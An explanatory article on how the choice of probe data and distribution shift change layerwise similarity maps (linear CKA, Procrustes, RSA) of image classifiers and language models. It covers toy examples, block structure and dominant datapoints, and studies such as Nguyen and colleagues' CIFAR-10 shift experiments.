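# How distribution shift affects representational similarity analysis of neural networks

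## What is a layerwise similarity map, and why does it depend on the inputs?

Representational similarity analysis is a family of methods for comparing the internal states of neural networks. A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a sequence of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. Two networks can give the same answers with quite differently arranged activations, and neighbouring layers of one network can be nearly identical or have little in common. The methods come from neuroscience. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models, although no single brain cell or voxel corresponds to any single unit of a model.

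Every such comparison needs inputs, because a network has no activations until it processes data. These inputs are called the probe data, and they are usually the test images from the dataset the network was trained on. A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the training data and the probe data. It can change the result of a comparison even when the networks stay the same.

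### From a set of inputs to a heatmap

Suppose a researcher wants to make a similarity map of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. The researcher runs all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through the network and records the activations at every layer. Each layer's activations form a matrix with one row per image and one column per neuron. This matrix is the layer's representation, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the term the same way. Convolutional layers produce a grid of values for each image, which the researcher can flatten into one row. An early layer with 16 channels of 32 by 32 values gives 16,384 columns, so its representation is a 10,000 by 16,384 matrix. Later layers have different numbers of columns, but they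 can still be compared because the comparison needs only the same images in the same order.

The next step is to compute a similarity score for every pair of layers and plot the scores as a heatmap. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) drew such maps for ResNets of many sizes. Both axes run from the input layer to the output layer, and bright squares mark similar pairs. They included every intermediate step of the computation, so each map has far more rows than the network's nominal depth.

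The similarity maps of their smaller networks show a checkerboard pattern. A ResNet has shortcut connections that add the input of a group of layers to the group's output. Representations just after such an addition resemble each other more than they resemble those inside the groups, which creates the alternating squares. In very wide or very deep networks, a large bright square called the block structure appears on top of this pattern. A few inputs with very large activations produce it.

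A map can also compare two networks that process the same inputs, with rows for the layers of one and columns for the layers of the other. In a map of a single network, the diagonal always equals 1 because each layer is compared with itself, and the map is symmetric about that diagonal. Neither property is guaranteed between networks, even if they share an architecture and differ only in their initial random weights. A bright diagonal in a between-network map therefore shows that corresponding layers of the two networks represent the inputs similarly.

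A map comparing layers within one network can differ from a map comparing layers across two training runs. Nguyen and colleagues found that the two maps closely resemble each other for a small ResNet, but not for wide and deep networks. In those networks, each run's own map has a bright block, yet the layers in one run's block are highly dissimilar to those in another's. Two within-network maps can therefore look alike even when the underlying representations have little in common.

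### The score: linear CKA

Most of these maps use linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing network layers. Let X be the representation of one layer and Y that of another, both with one row for each of the same n inputs. Centre them first, by subtracting from every column its mean over the n inputs. Then

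CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix.

The matrix YᵀX has one entry for each pair of neurons, one from each layer. Each entry is, up to a constant factor, the covariance of the two neurons' activations over the probe data. The numerator sums the squares of these covariances, and the denominator rescales the sum so that the score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical representations.

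Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each table has a row and a column for every input, and its entries are inner products that measure how similar two inputs are in that layer. A high CKA score therefore means that the pattern of similarities between inputs is largely the same in both layers. In both forms of the numerator, every term depends on the probe data, and the network's weights affect it only through the activations these inputs produce.

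Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA in terms of principal components, the directions along which a representation varies most. The numerator becomes a sum over pairs of components, one from each layer, in which the squared alignment of each pair is multiplied by the variance of both components, so directions with large variance dominate the score. The variance along a direction depends on both the layer and the probe data, and most of the effects of distribution shift on linear CKA come from this dependence on the probe data.

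Linear CKA does not change if we rotate or reflect a layer's activations, which includes renumbering its neurons, or if we multiply them all by the same constant. It does change if we rescale only one neuron, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the weighted sums of neurons in two layers that correlate best, and its result does not change under any invertible linear transformation, including rescaling one neuron. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every index with this broader invariance gives the same result for all full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs. The early layer above is one such representation, with 16,384 columns for 10,000 images.

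"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested whether similarity measures can match corresponding layers across ten networks with the same design but different random initial weights. For each layer in one network, the test picked the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both were at the same position. Matches were correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between about 1% and 15% with the CCA variants. This is good evidence that CKA captures something real about layers. However, the test used only CIFAR-10 networks and CIFAR-10 images, so it doesn't show how CKA behaves on other networks or images.

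Another common score is RSA in its narrow sense, which builds a table of distances between all pairs of inputs for each of two systems and then correlates the tables, usually by rank. With 10,000 images, each table has almost 50 million distinct entries. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the distance table as a summary of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasizes, and note that the method can also compare processing stages of one model. The analyst chooses the distance measure, and RSA's invariances depend on that choice.

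Procrustes distance measures how much two representations still differ after rotating or reflecting one to fit the other as closely as possible. It is the minimum of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. Zero means a perfect match, and larger values mean less similarity. The unnormalized distance is sensitive to overall scale, so researchers often scale both matrices to the same norm first.

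Much of the debate about these measures concerns which transformations a good score should ignore. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, a study of how speech models represent vowels, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) object that this debate cannot settle the choice of inputs. The choice of probe data determines the rows of a representation matrix before the matrix is computed. Rotations and rescalings act on the columns afterwards, so making a score invariant to them does not remove the effect of that choice.

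### A network with two coordinates

A very small network can show the size of the effect. Suppose each input has two independent coordinates, the shape of an object and the brightness of its background. Layer 1 passes both on unchanged. Layer 2 passes on the shape but divides the brightness by ten, much as a classifier might learn to shrink a feature that doesn't help with its task.

Call the variance of the shape coordinate over the probe data a, and that of the background b. Because the coordinates are independent, all three matrices in the formula are diagonal. Up to a common factor that cancels, XᵀX has the entries a and b, YᵀX has a and b/10, and YᵀY has a and b/100. Hence

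CKA = (a² + b²/100) / ( √(a² + b²) · √(a² + b²/10,000) )

The weights of the network are in this formula as the fixed numbers 100 and 10,000. Everything else comes from the probe data.

| Probe data | Shape variance (a) | Background variance (b) | Linear CKA, layer 1 with layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes and backgrounds vary equally | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Many shapes, almost uniform backgrounds | 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
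| Almost identical shapes, many backgrounds | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 |

On images with almost uniform backgrounds, layer 2 looks like a copy of layer 1 because there is hardly any background variation for it to shrink. Someone who saw only this map might well conclude that layer 2 was redundant.

When the images have almost identical shapes, the score drops to 0.20, so the two layers look nearly unrelated. In layer 1, the background accounts for 91% of the variance, so two images are close together if their backgrounds match. After the shrinking, shape accounts for 91%, so two images are close if their shapes match. The two layers therefore place different pairs of images close together. All three scores are correct, but each describes the layers only on the inputs used to compute it, and no score can be computed without a set of inputs.

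Procrustes distance also depends on the inputs. With both matrices scaled to norm 1, it is 0.67 for the balanced images, 0.27 for the uniform backgrounds and 0.92 for the almost identical shapes, which ranks the three cases in the same order as CKA. CCA gives a perfect score in all three cases because layer 2 is an invertible linear transformation of layer 1. But CCA also treats a tenfold shrinkage as no difference at all, and in wide layers it has the problem that Kornblith and colleagues proved.

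The toy network is linear, so its layers apply the same transformation to every input, and only the mix of inputs changes. In a real network, many neurons are active for some inputs and inactive for others, so unfamiliar data can also activate neurons that hardly responded to the training images. Real maps can therefore change in ways that reweighting fixed directions would not produce.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical treatment of when networks that solve the same task must have matching representations, remarks more generally that a CKA score from a finite set of inputs establishes similarity only for the sampled representations, unless that set is "determining" for the task. In the toy case, images with almost uniform backgrounds do not reveal the one operation that layer 2 performs, and adding more images of the same sort would not help.

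### Kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" covers very different situations, and it helps to distinguish four of them. The mildest is corruption, which adds noise, blur or some other perturbation to the same images without changing the objects or the correct labels. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 can be tested on a standard corrupted version of its test set.

A larger shift introduces new classes from the same kind of source, and CIFAR-100 is the usual example. It shares no classes with CIFAR-10, but its images were collected by the same procedure, so they are similar in size, framing and general look. An unrelated domain is a larger shift still. Patch Camelyon, for example, consists of microscope images of tissue, with colours and textures that hardly occur in CIFAR-10 photographs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*,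 ran the same CIFAR-10 networks on all three datasets and treated them as increasing degrees of shift.

The fourth kind is a narrow subset of the training distribution, such as the images of a single class. It is easy to overlook because each input is ordinary on its own. *Wild Comparisons* (Brown, Shapiro and colleagues) examines this case alongside out-of-distribution data. Images of frogs are familiar to a network trained on CIFAR-10, but in a set of only frogs, whatever separates frogs from ships no longer varies, leaving only the variation among frogs. The probe set with almost identical shapes is an exaggerated version of this.

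*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) makes a coarser distinction, between shifts that preserve the labels and shifts that introduce a new task with its own labels. Corruption is a shift of the first kind, while CIFAR-100 and Patch Camelyon are shifts of the second. The distinction matters when relating a map to performance, because a CIFAR-10 classifier can be right or wrong about a blurred frog, but none of its ten labels is correct for a tissue sample.

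Comparisons between networks often involve an unintended distribution shift. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100 and computed similarity scores on both test sets. Each test set was unfamiliar to half of the networks. They concluded that the early layers of the two groups are similar. Scores from both test sets support that conclusion better than scores from only one would.

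### Shape, level and ranking

If a researcher swaps the probe data and reports that "the similarity changed", the statement can mean several things.

A claim based on a similarity map may concern the map's shape, such as where the bright squares lie, whether there is a checkerboard, or whether a block covers the later layers. Claims about how one network is organised, such as that a long run of layers does nearly the same thing, depend on this shape. The shape can stay the same even when the scores change considerably. If all scores inside a block fell from 0.9 to 0.7, and those outside it from 0.5 to 0.3, the block would still be visible.

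A claim may also concern the level of a score, meaning its numerical value. The toy network has only one score, which changed from 0.71 to 0.995 or 0.20 depending on the images. The statement that two layers or two networks have a similarity of 0.8 is a claim about level, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset.

The remaining possibility concerns the ranking of pairs of models, such as whether model A is closer to B than to C. Many published conclusions have this form, and a ranking can stay the same even when every score changes, for example if a new dataset lowers all scores by a tenth. Khaous and Wisniewski call the average shift over all the systems compared the common effect, and the variance of the shift across systems the differential effect. A purely common effect changes the scores without changing their order, so conclusions about ranking still hold.

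Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, build their method on the same separation. They compute CKA scores for many pairs of vision models on each of two datasets, then correlate the two lists of scores. A uniform rise or fall in the scores doesn't affect the correlation, so it measures how far the relative positions of the pairs carry over between datasets. They motivate this comparison by suggesting that two models could be very similar on images of raccoons but dissimilar on images of sunflowers.

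The ranking of networks by similarity can change with the inputs, as the toy example shows when two networks are added. Network A passes both coordinates on, B divides the background by ten, and C divides the shape by ten. On the balanced images, A's similarity to both B and C is 0.71. On images with almost uniform backgrounds, its similarity is 0.995 to B and 0.20 to C. On images with almost identical shapes, it is 0.20 to B and 0.995 to C.

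Real datasets seldom differ as neatly as those in the toy example. Brown and colleagues report that the scores between models change on out-of-distribution data and on subsets of the training distribution, but that relative changes are small "for reasonable datasets". The toy example shows only that rankings and the shape of a map can change while the networks stay the same. How often either changes in practice has to be tested empirically.

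## Which shifts leave the map intact, and which change it?

The most direct evidence comes from one experiment on image classifiers, in an appendix to Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 paper on the origins of the block structure. They kept the networks fixed and changed only the images. The block structure remained under small shifts, but a large shift produced very different maps.

### CIFAR-10 networks on unfamiliar images

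Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets of many sizes on CIFAR-10. Their deep networks have standard width and 32 to 164 layers, while their wide networks have 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the standard number of channels. They ran several test sets through networks of varying depth and width, without retraining, and drew a linear CKA map for each pairing of network and test set. Computing a map doesn't require labels, so the new images don't have to belong to a CIFAR-10 class.

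| Probe data | Difference from the CIFAR-10 test images | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | Block in the larger networks |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Same images with added perturbations | Block remains |
| CIFAR-100 | Different classes, same collection procedure | Block remains |
| Patch Camelyon | Microscope images of tissue | Significantly different structure |

Only the larger networks had a block to begin with. At standard width, the 110- and 164-layer networks had one, but the 44-layer network did not. Among the 38-layer networks, the one with ten times the standard width had a block, but the one with twice the standard width did not. How large a network must be to have a block depends on the amount of training data, since small networks that have no block after training on CIFAR-10 develop one when trained on smaller datasets.

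Tissue images can produce a block in networks trained on them. In other experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, networks trained on Patch Camelyon show a clear block on Patch Camelyon images, and 80 layers are enough to produce it. Image size doesn't explain the changed maps either, because the researchers cropped the tissue images to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The changed maps must therefore come from the combination of tissue images with weights learned from CIFAR-10.

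The CIFAR-100 result also depends on the weights. Among networks trained on CIFAR-100, the block appeared only in deeper networks, so Nguyen and colleagues added networks with 218 and 224 layers. Shallower networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a block on the same CIFAR-100 images. So a block in a map of CIFAR-100 images may reflect what the network learned from another dataset.

### How far the result reaches

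Nguyen and colleagues compared the maps by eye. Their phrase "significantly different" describes how the heatmaps look and isn't based on a statistical test. They reported no numerical comparison, such as the correlation between the entries of two maps or the distance the edges of the block moved. Visual comparison is probably good enough for a bright square that covers half the map, but it is less reliable for subtler features, such as the checkerboard in smaller networks. It also can't show how much the scores inside a surviving block changed. Those scores may well have changed a good deal, since Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that inputs from a different distribution significantly affect both CKA and Procrustes scores.

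The ordering of the datasets is also informal, because Nguyen and colleagues rank them by distance from CIFAR-10 without measuring that distance. A different criterion could give a different order. CIFAR-100 is further away than corrupted CIFAR-10 in terms of classes, because corrupting an image doesn't change its class. But a clean CIFAR-100 photograph could easily have pixel values closer to the training data than a CIFAR-10 photograph covered in noise.

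Corruption also varies greatly in strength. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit image representations, uses ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of the large photograph collection ImageNet. ImageNet-C has 19 kinds of corruption, including fog, frost and Gaussian noise, each at five levels of severity. *SwordBench* leaves out the fifth level because the corruption often hides the object. For CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from the third level and shot noise from the fourth. Nguyen and colleagues treat corrupted CIFAR-10 as one dataset, so their result doesn't show whether the block survives the most severe corruptions as well as the mild ones.

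Patch Camelyon's tissue images differ from CIFAR-100's photographs in colour, texture and composition, and any of these differences could be responsible for the new map. The experiment includes no intermediate datasets, such as sketches or satellite images, so it can't show where the map starts to change.

The networks are also a narrow sample. All are ResNets trained on small images, with only random flips and small translations to vary the training data. When Nguyen and colleagues also varied the colours of the training images, the block was smaller to begin with. They acknowledge that their work mainly concerns large networks trained on relatively small datasets, and that language models trained on much bigger and more varied data need separate study.

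Even where the block survives, the layers inside it may not be representing the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues followed a 110-layer network through 300 passes over the training data. Its map hardly changed after the 20th pass, but the representations inside the block kept changing for much longer, as did the set of few images that produced it (the "dominant datapoints"). Although the weights changed in that experiment and the images did not, it shows that a map can keep its shape while its content changes. A surviving block on CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence that the network treats the new images as it treats familiar ones.

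### Early and late layers

Later work has tested many more kinds of shift, though mostly by comparing one network with another. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of networks on ImageNet, with the same architecture but different random seeds within each pair. They used two ResNets and two VGG networks, an older design without shortcut connections. For each layer, they made a Procrustes fit and then correlated the two networks' activations, so a higher score here means greater similarity. Their scores correspond to the diagonal of a between-network map.

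They computed these scores on ordinary ImageNet test images and on 17 altered datasets, all with the same 16 broad classes, such as bear, clock and truck. Some alterations are mild, such as lowering the contrast or turning half the images grey. Others leave little of the original photograph, reducing it to a black silhouette or an edge drawing, or combining the shape of one class with the texture of another.

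Early layers of the two networks were about as similar on the altered images as on ordinary ones, but later layers were clearly less similar. The same happened in a pair of ResNets trained without labels, so the effect doesn't depend on learning to name the classes. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers detect edges and textures, which occur in almost any image, whereas later layers encode features specific to the task.

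This is better evidence than a visual comparison of a few heatmaps, because it rests on numerical scores from 17 datasets. But the layer-by-layer curves average over all 17, so they don't show whether silhouettes affect the later layers more than rotated photographs do. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that deeper layers diverge in proportion to the shift, but they base this on network accuracy for each dataset, not on a measured distance between images. They also studied vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, but their transformer results don't cover shifted images.

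Two networks can respond differently to silhouettes, which lowers the similarity between them, while each network's own late layers remain as similar to one another as before. The blocks of separate training runs already show this pattern on familiar images. A drop in similarity between networks therefore doesn't imply that the late-layer corner of a within-network map changes first under a shift.

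Brown and colleagues did compare different layers of the same model. In the abstract of their 2024 workshop paper, they mention an "intriguing depth-based pattern" in the similarity between layers and suggest that it could offer insight into how models process out-of-distribution data. They don't describe the pattern in the abstract, so we can't tell from it whether their results agree with those of Kapoor and colleagues.

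### Language models on different texts

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) report the closest counterpart to the CIFAR-10 experiment for language models in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*. They wanted to find the layers that change most during fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) without needing the fine-tuning data, so they needed a property of the model that stays the same whichever text they use to measure it.

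They took the activations for the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each text and computed linear CKA between layers. They averaged each layer's similarity to its neighbours, usually two on either side. For layer 12, this is the mean of its CKA scores with layers 10, 11, 13 and 14. A low value means that the representation changes quickly around that layer. Plotting these averages over all layers gives a curve that summarises the band of the similarity map next to the diagonal.

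The five main models were the chat versions of LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1 8B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The texts came from five datasets:

- Alpaca has 52,000 instructions with responses generated by an OpenAI model.
- Dolly has 15,000 instructions and responses written by people.
- GSM8K has 8,500 school mathematics problems.
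- BoolQ has about 16,000 yes/no questions, each with a passage that often comes from Wikipedia.
- OpenBookQA has about 6,000 multiple-choice questions on elementary science.

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the representation changed markedly between the 8th and 14th layers on all five datasets, and very little after the 15th. When Liu and colleagues ranked the layers by average similarity on each dataset, the rankings agreed. Their full heatmaps look clearly different from model to model but much the same across datasets. They call the layers they identify "data-oblivious".

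This supports a claim about the shape of the map but not about the level of the scores, because the curve for school mathematics could lie well below the curve for Wikipedia questions and still give the same ranking of layers.

Five datasets of this kind are not enough to justify the name "data-oblivious". All of them consist of instructions or questions, and the five models had already been trained to respond to such prompts. Meta and Microsoft have not published the full training data, so outsiders can't measure how far each dataset is from it, but none seems far. School mathematics and elementary science questions probably differ about as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do, rather than as photographs and tissue images do. The comparison includes no corrupted text or random strings, so it doesn't test the effect of a large shift.

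*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for LLaDA, a language model that starts from a masked text and fills it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The curve of similarity between adjacent layers stayed high and kept broadly the same shape on three tasks. But all three tasks involve arithmetic, and the curves use cosine similarity between individual token vectors. Each layer of such a network adds its output to a running total, so adjacent layers would probably look similar on almost any input.

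### Comparisons between language models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used a wider range of texts. They drew between-network maps for 24 openly available language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, comparing layers by their nearest neighbors instead of with CKA. For each of 2,048 texts, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations in a given layer, then counted how many of those were also among the ten most similar in a layer of another model.

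On text from web pages, the similarity map for every pair of models had a bright diagonal, meaning that layers at the same relative depth were most similar. The diagonal generally remained on other web text, such as film reviews. It was much weaker when one model was given passages from English books and the other German translations of them. Because the two models processed different texts, part of the drop may come from the translation rather than from how either model represents German. This result is therefore not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which every layer in a map processed the same images.

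A map can also change on ordinary text, as Wolfram and Schein found when they compared the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B with the version tuned to follow instructions. On web text, the two versions matched closely at every depth. On prompts that test instruction-following, the two versions' later layers were much less similar. Someone who had used only web text would have concluded that the tuning left the activations nearly unchanged. The instruction prompts were ordinary inputs for the tuned model, but the two versions had learned to respond to them differently.

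In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence within mathematics. They compared six base models with versions trained further to reason. For each model, they computed CKA between 11 points in every layer and condensed the resulting map into one coordinate per layer. Layers with similar relationships to the rest of the network received similar coordinates. The base and reasoning models had profiles with similar overall shapes, which differed mainly in a limited span of neighbouring layers.

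The position of that span depended on the problems. Lee and colleagues first located it with 87 problems from the MATH benchmark, then repeated the analysis with problems from AIME, a harder competition for school students. The span from the 2024 AIME problems overlapped the original one in only two of the six model pairs, and the span from the 2025 problems overlapped it in none.

This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who looked at the overall shape of one model's curve. Lee and colleagues subtracted two nearly identical profiles, and a slight change in either can move the point where they differ most. When Lee and colleagues copied the original span's weights from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model, mathematical accuracy rose on average. Spans located with AIME problems, Wikipedia text or random words generally worked less well. Some of the movement between problem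 sets may be sampling noise, since each AIME set has only 30 problems. Repeating the analysis with a second set of MATH problems would show how far the span moves without any distribution shift.

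## Why do some shifts preserve the block pattern and others remove it?

Nguyen and colleagues found that the few images that produce the block share a simple feature, often the colour of the background. Whether a new dataset shows the block therefore probably depends on whether it contains such images. This is an inference from the algebra of CKA and from experiments with unshifted data.

### How one component can decide the score

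Every image has a coordinate along each principal component of a layer. Let uᵢ be the list of all images' coordinates on the i-th component of layer X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance along that component. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for layer Y. Kornblith and colleagues' decomposition of linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / ( √Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ² )

The term uᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two lists of coordinates. It is close to 1 or −1 if the two components order and space the images in the same way, and 0 if they are unrelated.

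Suppose the first component accounts for almost all the variance in both layers. The λ₁μ₁ term in the numerator is then much larger than the others, and the denominator is close to λ₁μ₁, so the score is approximately (u₁ · v₁)², the squared cosine between the first components.

The first component doesn't need to be nearly that large. For example, two layers could share their first component exactly and each have 99 other components of variance 1 that are orthogonal to all of the other layer's components. If the shared component has variance s, the numerator is s² and the denominator is s² + 99.

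| Variance of the shared component (s) | Its share of each layer's variance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |

In the top row, the layers share one component out of 100 and half of their variance is unrelated, yet the score is 0.99. The formula squares the variances, so a component with half the variance can dominate the score. The rows differ only in the variance of one component, and that variance depends on the probe data.

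Real networks with a block fit this description. Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found that the first component explains most of the variance in the layers of the block, and that a map of the squared cosines between first components looks much like the CKA map. When they removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block almost disappeared. In networks without a block, the first component explained little of the variance, and the map of squared cosines looked little like the CKA map. Wide networks without shortcut connections also had blocks, so the block doesn't depend on shortcuts.

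### The images behind the component

The first component can be strong because all images differ moderately along it, or because a few images lie extremely far out. To find out which, Nguyen and colleagues plotted each test image's coordinate on it. The distribution had two separate peaks. Most images had small coordinates, but the dominant datapoints had coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the median. In a 164-layer network, the same images dominated at layers 250 and 500 (the numbers exceed 164 because they include intermediate steps of the computation). In networks without a block, the distribution had a single peak, and the images with the largest coordinates differed from layer to layer.

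The dominant images for a given network looked alike. In one training run of the 164-layer network they all had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. For networks trained on tissue images, they shared a clear pink background in some cases and large dark spots in others. Dominant images also produced much larger activations overall than a typical image, and the size of an image's activations correlated strongly with its coordinate on the first component.

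To test whether these images cause the block, the researchers removed the images with the largest coordinates from the test set and drew the map again without changing the network. They did this for three training runs of the 164-layer network. Removing the top 10% of images eliminated the block in all three, and in one of them removing 1% was enough. The number of dominant images varies between networks, which probably explains the difference. In one random batch of 128 images, 14 were dominant for a very wide 38-layer network but only 2 for a 164-layer one.

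Nguyen and colleagues also tested the background colour on its own by filling a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top-left pixel. These plain squares activated the layers even more strongly than the original photographs, so strong activation requires neither an object nor a texture. The effect depended on the run. Solid blue strongly activated the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, while solid white did not, and the other network showed the reverse. Solid green did not strongly activate either network.

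Changes to the training can also weaken or remove the block. Varying the colours of the training images made it smaller, as expected if background colour produces it. The researchers also added a penalty that applied whenever the first principal component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. This "principal component regularisation" eliminated the block without reducing accuracy, which rose from 94.4% to 94.5% for the 164-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 75.2% for a 224-layer network on CIFAR-100. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network during training, eliminated the block at every network size they examined. In the largest networks, starting from pretrained weights or using much smaller training batches weakened the block but did not eliminate it.

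A large network can therefore do its task equally well with or without a block. Nguyen and colleagues are cautious about interpreting the small gains in accuracy, since any of these methods could affect performance in ways unrelated to the block. Under distribution shift, two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can react differently to new images because only one has a block that the shift could remove.

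### Scores that give less weight to distant points

Linear CKA is especially sensitive to dominant images because it uses inner products, which grow with the size of the activations. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other versions of CKA, one using cosine similarity, which ignores activation size, and one using a Gaussian kernel, which treats all pairs of distant images as about equally dissimilar. The blocks were weaker with both, but dominant images still affected the maps because they also share a direction and lie far from the other images. Removing the dominant images eliminated large blocks with every kernel tested.

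Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, went further and discarded the distant pairs. They compared layers of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and reproduced the block with a Gaussian version of CKA. When they kept only each image's nearest neighbours, the block became less pronounced in the later layers. With their own score, which also weights the neighbours by rank, it disappeared there. This agrees with the dominant-image account, because a few outlying images make up a very small part of all the neighbourhoods in a dataset. It also means that layers can agree on the large distances between images but not on the small ones.

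### Outliers in only one of the two layers

Dominant images raise the score when both layers contain them. When only one does, they lower it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how far. They start with a centred representation X and make a copy in which a fraction ρ of the images stay where they are and all others move a distance c in one common direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

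( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) · ( ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² ) · √D

Here m is the mean of the images that stayed in place, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all rows of X. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. It equals 1 if one component has all the variance, and the number of neurons if all components have equal variance.

Moving a single outlier away from the other images is equivalent, after centring, to keeping it in place and moving all the others together in the opposite direction. With 10,000 images, an outlier whose original row had average length, and an effective dimension of 100, the limit is 1/9,999 × 1 × 10, or about 0.001. The distances among the other 9,999 images have not changed, but the score is as low as it would be for two representations with almost nothing in common.

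This also explains why the blocks of separate training runs look so dissimilar in a between-network map. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have blue backgrounds and dominate one network, while 100 others have white backgrounds and dominate another. The two networks' first components then separate different images from the rest, and their squared cosine is about 0.0001. Any similarity between the networks on the remaining 9,800 images has little effect on the measured similarity.

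Davari and colleagues tested the effect on the last hidden layer of a small convolutional network, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They moved the representations of all images in one class away from the rest, in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly fell to about 0, although one linear classifier could classify both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA, but only over much larger distances.

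They then retrained networks to produce similarity maps of their choice while keeping the outputs the same. One network's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all its layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. They also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a goblin. In ResNet-34 networks with two to five times the normal width, they replaced the original map with that of a narrow network, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. When they inspected the network whose layers now looked alike, they found that a group of images from one class had moved far away from all the others, although the training objective had specified only the map.

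These manipulations are deliberate, and Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never encounter them. The dominant images are better evidence that outliers matter in practice, because they arise in ordinary training. The single-outlier result also applies less directly to the block maps, because Nguyen and colleagues used a version of CKA that leaves out each image's similarity to itself, which greatly reduces the weight of a lone outlier. A strong block in their maps needs several images that lie far out in the same direction.

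Unrelated variance can lower CKA even without outliers. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) starts with two identical representations and adds strong independent noise, spread over many neurons, to one of them. CKA then falls to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions the original representation occupies and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.03. If a corruption adds variation that one layer carries and another filters out, it could therefore lower the CKA between those layers without affecting the dominant images.

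### What this predicts for shifted data

The natural explanation is that a block persists when the new data still contain inputs that trigger the dominant component, and vanishes or changes when they don't. This fits the maps on shifted datasets. Most corruptions leave a blue background recognisably blue, and CIFAR-100 has many photographs with sky, sea or a plain white backdrop. Patch Camelyon's tissue images are mostly pink and purple, colours that seldom fill a CIFAR-10 photograph. But Nguyen and colleagues did not report which images, if any, dominated the CIFAR-10 networks on these datasets, so the shift experiment did not test this explanation.

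Their removal experiment comes closest to a test, because taking the blue-background images out of a test set changes the distribution of the probe data. The block disappears when the triggering images are missing and everything else stays the same. This doesn't establish that missing triggering images explain the result on the tissue images, which differ from CIFAR-10 in many other ways.

We can use the earlier example to estimate roughly how many triggering images a dataset needs. Suppose each layer still has 99 unrelated components, each with variance 1. Suppose also that each triggering image has a coordinate of 100 on the shared component, and all other images have 0.

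| Triggering images out of 10,000 | Variance of the shared component | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

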